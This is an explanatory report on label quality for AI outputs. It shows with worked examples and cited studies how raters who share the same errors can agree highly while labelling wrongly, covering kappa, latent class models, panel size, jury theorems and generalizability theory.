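# Why high agreement between human raters does not show that their labels of AI outputs are correct

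## Human labels of AI outputs and how their quality is judged

Companies and researchers who build AI systems pay people to label the systems' outputs. A rater reads an answer, runs a program or looks over a design, then marks it correct or incorrect, or picks the better of two. Developers train models on these labels and test models against them. They usually trust the labels when several raters, working separately, give the same ones. However, raters can agree on a wrong label if they make the same mistake.

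Suppose a language model has written a program that counts the days between two dates, and three raters have ten minutes each to judge whether it is correct. Each skims the code, tries a few dates (a birthday, last Christmas, the end of February in a leap year), checks the results against a calendar and says yes. But the program treats every fourth year as a leap year, and 1900 and 2100 are not leap years, so its count is off by a day when the period includes the end of February in either year. The raters all missed the bug because people with ten minutes try the dates that come to mind, and those rarely fall before 1900 or after 2100. They would have tried the same dates and agreed just as fully if the program had been correct, so their agreement can't be used to tell a correct program from this one.

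Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed in a median time of eleven and a half hours. Three evaluators each had up to twenty minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and their majority vote decided the result.

### Two kinds of label and their uses

An item is whatever the rater has to label, either one AI output or a pair of them. A correctness label is a judgment of whether an output is right, where there is a fact of the matter, as with the date program. A preference label is a judgment of which of two outputs is better. Two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong, which is why Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, caution that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preferences. But a preference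 label can still be mistaken, for example when a rater picks the longer answer because it looks more accurate and it is actually less accurate. Many real labels fall somewhere between the two kinds, such as answers to "would a client accept this?"

The labels have roughly four uses, one of which is training. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked model outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score new outputs, then trained the language model to produce outputs that scored highly. If the contractors tended to prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewarded it.

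Labels also serve as answer keys for datasets and benchmarks. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), for example, sorts 1,453 scientific citations into correct ones and various kinds of misrepresentation. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance among the things that depend on benchmark scores.

Finally, people use human labels to check automated judges, which are language models that label outputs in place of human raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how language-processing papers describe their human labelling, used a similar check. The team accepted Gemini 3.1 Pro to read some 1,600 papers after it matched their own settled labels on 79.9% of entries, while their human labellers had matched one another on 79.2%. In a check like this, a model scores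 as correct when it repeats an error that the humans agreed on in the settled labels.

### Agreement, reliability, validity and shared error

Agreement is how often raters give the same item the same label. Reliability is broader, and means how far the labels would stay the same if someone repeated the labelling with other raters or on another day. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the label as a measure of what it is supposed to measure, which here is correctness. Psychometricians disagree about what validity requires, but for now this report uses the simpler definitions in Harvey and colleagues, where reliability means that a measurement can be repeated and validity means that it is correct.

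A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is perfectly reliable, in the sense that it gives the same reading every time in a room at constant temperature. A second thermometer from the same faulty batch will agree with it exactly, and so will eight more, but their agreement doesn't reveal the fault. Finding it requires a reference from outside the batch, such as a bath of melting ice, which is at 0°C whatever the thermometers read.

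Several raters can make the same mistake on the same item for the same reason. This shared error produces false agreement, in which all or nearly all of the raters give the same wrong label.

Caban gives a starker case from automatic grading. A rule that marks an answer correct whenever it contains the word "Paris" will pass the reply "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" to a question about the capital of France. Repeating the grading would never expose the problem, because the rule gives the same result every time, and there is no second rater who might object.

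In 1980, the content-analysis theorist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished stability, reproducibility and accuracy, as Amidei, Piwek and Willis recount in *Agreement is overrated* (2019). Stability is whether a rater gives the same labels again later. Reproducibility is whether different raters, working independently, give the same labels. Accuracy is how closely the labels match a known standard. Computational linguists mostly settled on reproducibility, which has the practical advantage that it can be computed without a known standard.

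### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa on 100 items

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 programs.

| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: correct | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Rater A: incorrect | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They give the same label on 88 programs, so percent agreement, written $P_o$, is 0.88. That sounds high, but both raters say "correct" most of the time, and two people who do that will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient from 1960, subtracts the luck. It first works out how often the raters would match if each kept the same overall share of "correct" labels but scattered them over the programs at random:

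$$P_e = 0.86 \times 0.86 + 0.14 \times 0.14 \approx 0.76$$

Kappa is then the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.88 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} \approx 0.50$$

Whether an agreement score of 0.50 is acceptable depends on the scale used. It counts as "moderate" on the popular verbal scale by Landis and Koch (1977), but Krippendorff's scale requires at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions, so the data would be discarded. Amidei and colleagues point out that the choice of scale is arbitrary and depends on the task.

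Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Different people may rate different items, as long as each item gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

The correction for luck matters most when nearly all the labels are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual points in peer reviews were correct. On 568 points from human-written reviews, pairs of annotators agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12. These figures imply that luck alone would have produced agreement of about 83%, as happens when both annotators mark roughly nine in ten points as correct. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates luck differently, is 0.81 for the same labels. On the verbal scale,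 that counts as "almost perfect" agreement, while a kappa of 0.12 counts as "slight".

The Remote Labor Index shows the same effect in the opposite case, where nearly everything fails. Its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. This comparison is rough because the 2.5% comes from majority votes for a single agent, and individual evaluators may have been more generous. The evaluators also had to write down their reasons, which is a separate kind of evidence. But we can't tell from the 94.4% alone whether they judged carefully or rejected almost everything out of habit. The same agreement rate would be much stronger evidence of careful judgment if the agent had passed half its projects.

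Correcting for luck is therefore worthwhile, but it does nothing about shared error because, as the table above shows, neither $P_o$ nor $P_e$ uses any information about which programs actually work.

For example, two raters might check the same 100 programs. They both pass 80 that work, both reject 8 that don't, and disagree on 12 faulty ones because only one of them catches each bug. If each rater catches six of those bugs, each is right on 94 programs. With half the time, both might miss all 12 bugs. They would then agree on all 100 programs, passing 92 and rejecting 8, but each would be right on only 88.

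| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Each rater's accuracy | 94% | 88% |
| Faulty programs each rater passes | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Both agreement figures reach their maximum while the labels get worse. The false approval rate (last row), which is the share of wrong outputs that raters label correct, doubles.

Kappa corrects only for the matches that two raters would produce by coincidence if they labeled independently. When raters share a blind spot, they both approve the same faulty programs, and kappa counts those matches as agreement beyond chance. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 have the same problem because they are also calculated only from the labels. How much accuracy a given level of agreement implies depends on how often the raters are wrong on the same items, which no agreement coefficient measures.

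The halved time limit is a thought experiment, but James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these coefficients, that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons".

### How research teams judge labels in practice

For a long time, many teams did not even check whether their raters agreed. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated computer-generated text. Only 24 (18%) reported any measure of agreement, most often percent agreement, which does not correct for agreement by chance.

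Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 labelling tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. Most papers reported how they recruited raters (90.4% of tasks) and how many items the raters labelled (86.0%). Far fewer reported whether the raters had any training (18.7%) or released the instructions (34.1%). Papers also often omitted agreement values and how disputes were handled. They reported less about tasks in which people judged model outputs than about tasks that built datasets, and this gap lasted throughout the period. The sample came from a keyword search for papers that foreground human labelling, so the true reporting rates are, if anything, probably lower.

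Caban reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related topics, published between 2022 and 2026. According to Caban's table, 26 reported no recognised inter-rater statistic, and five more reported only percent agreement, including InstructGPT at 72–77%. So 31 of the 55 papers lack a figure corrected for chance agreement.

Caban deliberately chose papers to cover different ways of going wrong, so the survey shows that prominent papers omit these statistics but not how common the omission is across the field. One of the nine categories consisted of benchmarks with automatic grading, where nobody would expect a figure for human raters. Five of the 26 papers, including James's guide, ran no rating study, and leaving those out gives 21 of 50. Caban also classed 80% of the papers as having a mismatched, incomplete or absent statistic, but that figure is less certain. When three language models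 repeated the classification, the figures from Caban and the models ranged from 61% to 84%.

Papers that report agreement often offer it as the only evidence that their labels are good. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) states that a fundamental assumption of the method is that data are reliable when several annotators agree. This is reasonable as a claim about reliability, but not if "reliable" is taken to mean "correct". In *Beyond Agreement*, a position paper on educational AI, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that this confusion is common in their field and that high agreement can hide shallow or flawed labels.

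Harvey and colleagues give the fullest account of how teams come to treat agreement between raters as a proxy for the truth. They reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They found that teams do this routinely, for instance by taking the majority label as the correct answer. The practice is understandable, because teams need raters only for items whose true labels they don't already have, so on most items they can only compare the raters with one another.

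Seven of the ten researchers interviewed had calculated agreement between raters. Four had compared labels with a reference set, usually one made by experts. Eight had looked through a sample by eye to see whether it passed the "sniff test", though they rarely wrote up the result. Several said that high agreement does not imply high correctness, but that they aimed for it anyway because outsiders expect to see it. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. The interviews covered only ten researchers, all in North America, so they cannot show how widespread this attitude is.

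Reliability also includes whether raters agree with their own earlier labels, but few papers measure this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others (2025) that found 56 such papers in an archive of more than 80,000.

Some teams add an outside check. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, two annotators labeled two small samples, and an expert then checked the labels. On the first sample, 15 citations, kappa was 0.76 and the expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels. On the second, 49 citations, kappa was 0.63 and the expert confirmed all of them. Samples this small prove little about the relation between kappa and correctness, but the labels were worse in the sample with higher agreement, which kappa alone would not have shown.

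When labels do go wrong, Harvey and colleagues trace the trouble to five sources, which the date program can illustrate:

- **Error:** the rater did not follow the instructions, say by never running the program.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions leave the verdict open. Does the program have to handle dates before 1900?
- **Impossibility:** the item itself lacks the information, for example because the program needs a file that the rater does not have.
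- **Subjectivity:** the verdict depends on the rater's own values or beliefs, as with whether the code is readable enough.
- **Identity:** the wrong sort of rater gave the label, such as a language model in a project that wanted human preferences.

Each of the five sources of error needs its own remedy. If the instructions are vague, for example, the team has to rewrite them rather than retrain the raters, and if a file is missing, the team has to supply it. Teams usually start looking for the source when raters disagree, but raters can also agree despite any of the five. Three raters in a hurry may all skip the same step, or three raters may misread a vague instruction in the same way.

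Penalizing raters for disagreement can make agreement an even less reliable sign that labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others (2025) in which managers often blamed raters for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them, even when the task was more likely the cause. Raters who expect this have a reason to give the label they think others will give.

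## What agreement implies about accuracy

Inferring accuracy from agreement requires knowing the error correlation, which is how strongly one rater's mistakes are associated with another's on the same items. If it is 0, a mistake by one rater doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong on that item. If it is 1, the raters are wrong on exactly the same items.

### Two raters with the same accuracy

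Suppose two raters mark outputs as correct or incorrect, and each is right with probability $a$. If they err independently, both are right with probability $a^2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$. If their errors have correlation $\varphi$, each of these probabilities rises by $\varphi a(1-a)$, which is the covariance of two yes/no events that each happen with probability $1-a$:

$$P(\text{both right}) = a^2 + \varphi\, a(1-a)$$

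$$P(\text{both wrong}) = (1-a)^2 + \varphi\, a(1-a)$$

With only two labels to choose from, raters who are both wrong have given the same label. So agreement, $A$, is the sum of the two lines:

$$A = 1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\varphi)$$

Here are the results for 1,000 items and raters who are each right 80% of the time.

| | $\varphi = 0$ | $\varphi = 0.6$ | $\varphi = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 736 | 800 |
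| Both wrong | 40 | 136 | 200 |
| Raters disagree | 320 | 128 | 0 |
| Agreement | 68% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Share of agreed labels that are right | 94.1% | 84.4% | 80% |

The raters are equally accurate in all three columns, but the agreed labels get worse as agreement rises. A little algebra shows that this always happens when accuracy stays fixed above one half, since the share of agreed labels that are right equals

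$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - \frac{1}{2}}{A}$$

When raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 320 items, and a team that sends those items to an expert will catch most of the mistakes. If their errors are perfectly correlated, 200 items are labeled wrong, but the raters never disagree, so none of those items go to the expert.

Agreement can also rise because the raters have become more accurate. Two raters with independent errors who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. But the formula has two unknowns, accuracy and error correlation, and $A$ alone cannot determine both. An agreement of 87.2% fits raters who are each right 80% of the time with an error correlation of 0.6, and it also fits raters who are each right about 93% of the time with no error correlation.

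### Bounds that need no assumptions

Something does follow from agreement alone. When two raters disagree on a yes/no label, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on those items is one half. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If $s$ is the share of agreed labels that are right, the average accuracy of the two raters is $As + (1-A)/2$. Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

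$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \text{mean accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

At 87.2% agreement, mean accuracy lies between 6.4% and 93.6%. The upper limit means that the raters are wrong on at least 6.4% of items on average, whatever the correct labels are. At 100% agreement, mean accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the agreement does not show that any of the labels are correct. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the extreme case of two annotators who always choose the wrong one of two answers and still have perfect chance-corrected agreement.

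Few people would believe that raters are right only 6.4% of the time, but ruling that out requires knowing something about the raters or the task. Ruling out an accuracy of 80% requires the same kind of knowledge.

Low kappa, on the other hand, need not mean that the labels are bad. Suppose 95% of outputs are correct, and two raters are each right 90% of the time with independent errors. They agree on 82% of items, and kappa is only about 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter get a figure just below zero for this case, but they put the agreement itself at 90%, which is too high for independent errors.)

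If a team has measured how often each rater approves wrong outputs, it can bound false agreement more tightly. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two false approval rates. The share of wrong outputs that both raters approve then obeys the Fréchet bounds, a classical result about how far two events can overlap:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both approve}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) works through rates of 10% and 5%. Two raters who approve wrong outputs at those rates would both approve 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, but could both approve as many as 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either rater's accuracy. The share they both approve can be as low as zero unless the two rates add up to more than 100%. For example, hurried raters who approve 70% and 60% of wrong outputs must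 both approve at least 30% of them.

A team without reference answers can still prove that some shared errors exist. Gorbett and colleagues do this by giving raters each claim along with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Anyone who accepts both is wrong about one of them. In their illustration, two raters judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and this contradiction proves that they share an error. In the other four, at least one rater rejects the true claim, so the labels don't prove the shared error.

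They also prove that no method can do better without further assumptions. When both raters accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, they are either both right or both wrong, depending on whether the accepted claim is true, but their labels are the same in either case. So unlabelled data can establish a minimum for shared error, but the only guaranteed maximum is the rate of agreement.

### Three raters with independent errors

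Agreement reveals accuracy under the strong assumption that raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. This means that among wrong outputs, one rater's approval makes another's no more likely, and the same holds for rejections of correct outputs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used this assumption to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when the true facts are unknown. In one of their datasets, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

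The idea is easiest to see when each rater is equally likely to err on right and wrong outputs. Let $c_i = 2a_i - 1$, so that a rater who guesses has $c = 0$ and a perfect rater has $c = 1$. For raters $i$ and $j$ with independent errors,

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = c_i\, c_j$$

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

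$$c_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation, which uses no reference answers, gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. But $c_1 = -0.8$ also solves the equations, and it would make the raters right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. To rule out this second solution, the team has to assume that each rater is better than chance.

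Raters often approve wrong outputs more readily than they reject right ones, so the full model has two error rates for each rater, plus the share of outputs that are correct. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count $2R + 1$ unknowns for $R$ raters. The possible combinations of labels supply $2^R - 1$ independent frequencies. With two raters there are five unknowns and three frequencies, so the problem has no unique solution, while with three raters there are seven of each.

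Dawid and Skene used the EM algorithm to estimate the unknowns. The algorithm can start by treating the majority label as the truth and calculating each rater's error rates against it. It then uses those error rates to calculate how likely each output is to be correct, recalculates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Once it has the error rates, a team can do better than count votes. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that translates as follows. Only 20% of outputs are incorrect. Two raters call an output incorrect and a third calls it correct, but the two are prone to false alarms: they reject 40% and 30% of correct outputs. The third is more careful, approving 80% of correct outputs and only 10% of incorrect ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives

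$$\text{incorrect: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 \approx 0.010$$

$$\text{correct: } 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.077$$

So the chance that the output is incorrect is about 11%, although the majority said that it was.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per item. It assigned high certainty to most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This is an improvement if the annotators' errors are independent, but the certainty is calculated by assuming that they are, so it can't be evidence of independence. Passonneau and Carpenter also mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

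### When the errors are not independent

Take the raters who agree on 87.2% of items because their error correlation is 0.6. An analyst who assumes independence sets $\varphi = 0$ in the agreement formula and solves

$$0.872 = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two raters agree on 87.2% of binary labels, an analyst who assumes they are equally accurate and make errors independently would estimate that each is right 93% of the time ($a = 0.93$). If each rater is actually right 80% of the time, the analyst would put the error rate at 7% instead of 20%. Adding a third rater from the same pool doesn't correct the estimate. If all three pairs agree on 87.2% of items, the three-rater equations also give 93% for each rater.

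The analyst would not notice anything odd either, because with three raters the model has as many unknowns as data and will usually fit perfectly. Walter and Irwig show the problem in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Readers 1 and 3 agreed on 96.0% of the men, and each agreed with reader 2 on about 93.4%. The model therefore estimated that reader 2 missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others. Reader 2 may well have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the same data would arise if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. In that case, the model rates reader 2 as less accurate for not sharing those mistakes.

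With a fourth rater, there are 15 frequencies for 9 unknowns, which makes it possible to test whether the labels fit the independence assumption. Walter and Irwig warn that such a test may have little power. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, also found that it does not reliably detect violations. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of independence.

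The best evidence on how wrong these estimates can be comes from cases where the true answers later became available. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects several. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. Using only the test results, a latent class model estimated the tests' false-positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%. Comparison with a definitive test gave 40%, 36% and 54%. The model also underestimated how often each test missed a real impairment.

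In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades, then checked the answers against the registrar's records. Each question corresponds to a rater. Of the graduates who had received a D or an F, 26% denied it on the first question and 25% on the third. The model estimated these rates at 2% and 1%. Its estimates were too low because graduates who forgot or hid a bad grade on one question tended to do so on the other, and the model treated their consistent denials as true.

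Spencer explains why the estimated error rates are usually too low. The model has no access to the truth, so it constructs a hidden category that accounts for the agreement as well as possible. It counts a label as an error only when the label differs from that category, so it misses any difference between the category and the truth. In the two studies, only one of the twelve estimated error rates was above the true rate, by 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

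*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives the three-test estimates in closed form and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. The same weakness limits attempts to correct for correlated labels by weighting them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to the votes of nine language models, and on three of four datasets the method did no better than a simple majority vote.

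Assuming that reviewers err independently also causes trouble when a team collects labels one at a time until it feels sure. If reviewers are right 80% of the time and independent, each approval multiplies the odds that an output is correct by four. Starting from even odds, five approvals in a row give odds of 1,024 to 1. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, a study of quality control for labels, prove that updating the odds this way leads to certainty in a wrong label whenever a shared bias is strong enough that most reviewers approve the error.

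Yang and colleagues recommend considering two explanations for agreement. Either the label is right, or it is wrong and the reviewers share a bias in its favour. Sometimes both explanations predict the same rate of approval, so further reviews of the same kind can't show which is correct. If a team starts out 70% sure of a label and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a bias, its confidence settles at 84% however many more reviewers it asks.

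### Truth, shared error and individual error

Raters often give scores instead of yes/no labels, for instance from 0 to 100 for how accurate an answer is. It is then convenient to split rater $i$'s score for an item into three parts:

$$X_i = T + S + E_i$$

Here $T$ is the true score, $S$ is the error that all the raters in the pool share on that item, and $E_i$ is rater $i$'s own error. Suppose that the parts are uncorrelated, with variances $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ over the items. Two raters' scores have $T$ and $S$ in common, so the correlation between them is

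$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

This is the usual estimate of one rater's reliability, and it counts the shared error as if it were signal. The correlation between a rater's score and the truth, $v$, depends on the true part alone:

$$v^2 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The two fractions have the same denominator, and the numerator of $v^2$ is smaller or equal. Therefore $v^2 \le r$, or

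$$v \le \sqrt{r}$$

The square root of reliability is a ceiling on the correlation with the truth, and raters reach it only if they have no shared error. Two rater pools with the same reliability can be far apart in validity:

| | Pool without shared error | Pool with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the truth | 80 | 50 |
| Variance from shared error | 0 | 30 |
| Variance from individual error | 20 | 20 |
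| Correlation between two raters | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ceiling on correlation with the truth | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Actual correlation, one rater | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Actual correlation, average of five raters | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Averaging over five raters cuts the variance from individual error to a fifth but does not reduce the shared error. The reliability of the average is 0.95 in both pools. As more raters are added, reliability approaches 1, but in the pool with shared error the average's correlation with the truth never exceeds 0.79.

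The ceiling holds even if the shared error $S$ is correlated with the truth $T$, as it would be if raters overrated the worst answers. The variances of $T$ and $S$ would no longer simply add, but a score still couldn't correlate with the truth more strongly than the common part $T + S$ does, because individual error only weakens the correlation.

Yes/no labels don't split into uncorrelated parts, because an error on a correct output can only go in one direction. A similar relation holds anyway. When half the outputs are correct and raters err equally often on both kinds, the correlation between two raters' labels is

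$$r = (2a-1)^2 + 4a(1-a)\varphi$$

and $2a - 1$ is each rater's correlation with the truth. At 80% accuracy the truth contributes 0.36. An error correlation of 0.6 adds another 0.38, so more than half of the apparent reliability is shared error.

Correlations also miss any mistake that is the same on every item. If all raters score every answer ten points too high, $r$ and $v$ don't change.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) gives an example from ratings of classroom teaching. Language models matched the human labels so well that they looked "super-human" on standard metrics. Methods that allowed for errors in the labels then found spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings.

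### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Suppose $n$ raters score an item, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two raters' errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent raters would have error variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

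$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$.

| Raters in the panel | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When the correlation between raters' errors is 0.6, a hundred raters provide less information than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, and described the limits as "remarkably low". Kohli takes the formula for this calculation from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, and finds that nine language models provide about as much information as two independent ones.

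The formula uses the correlation between the raters' errors, which is 0.6 ($30/50$) in the pool with shared error above. The correlation between their scores, which is easy to use by mistake, is 0.8. Part of that correlation arises because both raters' scores reflect the true values, and agreement that comes from being right does not make raters redundant.

The formula describes the variance of an average, and doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose three raters are each right on 800 of 1,000 items, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.6. In every such panel, the effective number of raters is 1.4. The errors could still fall in either of these ways:

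| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 672 | 736 |
| Exactly one wrong | 192 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 192 |
| All three wrong | 136 | 72 |
| Majority vote right | 86.4% | 73.6% |
| Unanimous labels right | 83.2% | 91.1% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater in Panel A but less accurate in Panel B. In both panels, the raters are unanimous on 808 items and every pair agrees on 87.2% of items, so the team can't tell from the agreement figures which panel it has.

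### Correlated votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He proved in 1785 that if voters choose independently between two answers, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, with a probability that approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters and 98% with nine.

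In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's two premises, that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. Jurors see the same evidence and sit in the same hot room, so their votes can be correlated even if they never speak and even if we look only at guilty defendants. To make the votes independent, we have to hold constant everything that influences the jurors in common, including the evidence. But then the second premise can fail. For example, if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on camera, most jurors will get the case wrong.

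Their own version of the theorem allows for misleading cases. It requires only that helpful cases be at least as common as equally misleading ones. For instance, cases where each voter has a 70% chance of being right must be at least as common as cases where the chance is 30%. Larger groups are then more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. A very large group gets a case right if more than half of such voters would be right, and wrong otherwise.

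When that condition fails, a panel may gain almost nothing. For example, raters might be right 95% of the time on 800 ordinary programs but only 20% of the time on 200 programs with a bug that ten minutes of testing rarely reveals. One rater would then be right on 80% of all the programs. If the raters' errors are independent within each group, a majority of three would be right on 81.5%, a majority of nine on 80.4%, and a very large panel on 80%, because it would pass all 200 faulty programs.

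Influence between raters can have the same effect. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. If voters are right 80% of the time on their own, the majority of a large group is still almost certain to be right as long as voters copy the leader less than 37.5% of the time. Above that rate, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. Dietrich and List showed in 2004 that, similarly, when voters draw on a few common sources, even a huge group can be no more reliable than those sources.

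Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that large groups of correlated voters still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. That might happen in a loosely connected society, where each new voter shares information with only a few others. It won't happen when a team recruits more raters from the same pool and gives them the same instructions and time limit, because the average correlation between raters' errors stays the same.

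## Generalizability theory: which raters a reliability figure covers

Suppose a team reports that its labels have a reliability of 0.77. The figure estimates how closely the labels would match those of other people from the same rater pool, given the same instructions and the same ten minutes. It may be a poor guide to how experts with a whole afternoon would label the same outputs. In generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, researchers must state which other raters and conditions they want the figure to cover. The reliability depends on that choice, sometimes heavily.

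Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It extends classical test theory, which splits each score into a true score and a single random error term. As Brennan explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003), generalizability theory uses analysis of variance to estimate how much of the error comes from each source, such as raters or tasks. It also replaces the true score with an average over the conditions the researcher wants to generalize to.

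### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish. In education it is usually a student, and here it is an AI output. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which someone could have made the measurement. Raters are a facet because an output's score could have come from one rater or another. Rater pools, time limits and instruction wordings are also facets.

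The researcher must choose a universe of generalization, which is the set of conditions that a conclusion should hold for. An output's universe score is its average score over all those conditions. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan imagines one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters of student essays, and another who is interested in ratings by high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the first investigator's reliability figure may be useless to the second.

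In a generalizability study, or G-study, several raters score the same outputs, and the team estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source. In a decision study, or D-study, the team uses those estimates to predict the reliability of possible designs, such as three or nine raters per output. The D-study is mostly arithmetic and doesn't require new labels.

### Three raters or nine from one pool

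Take the simplest G-study, in which every rater from one pool scores every output. The score that rater $r$ gives output $o$ is

$$X_{or} = \mu + \nu_o + \nu_r + \nu_{or}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_o$ is how far the output's average lies above or below it, and $\nu_r$ is the rater's leniency. The remainder, $\nu_{or}$, mixes the rater's particular reaction to that output with random slips, such as a misclick. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, points out that nobody can separate such a mixture with only one observation per combination. To separate the reaction from the slips, a team would have to ask the same raters to score the same outputs again.

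The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance:

$$\sigma^2(X_{or}) = \sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{or}$$

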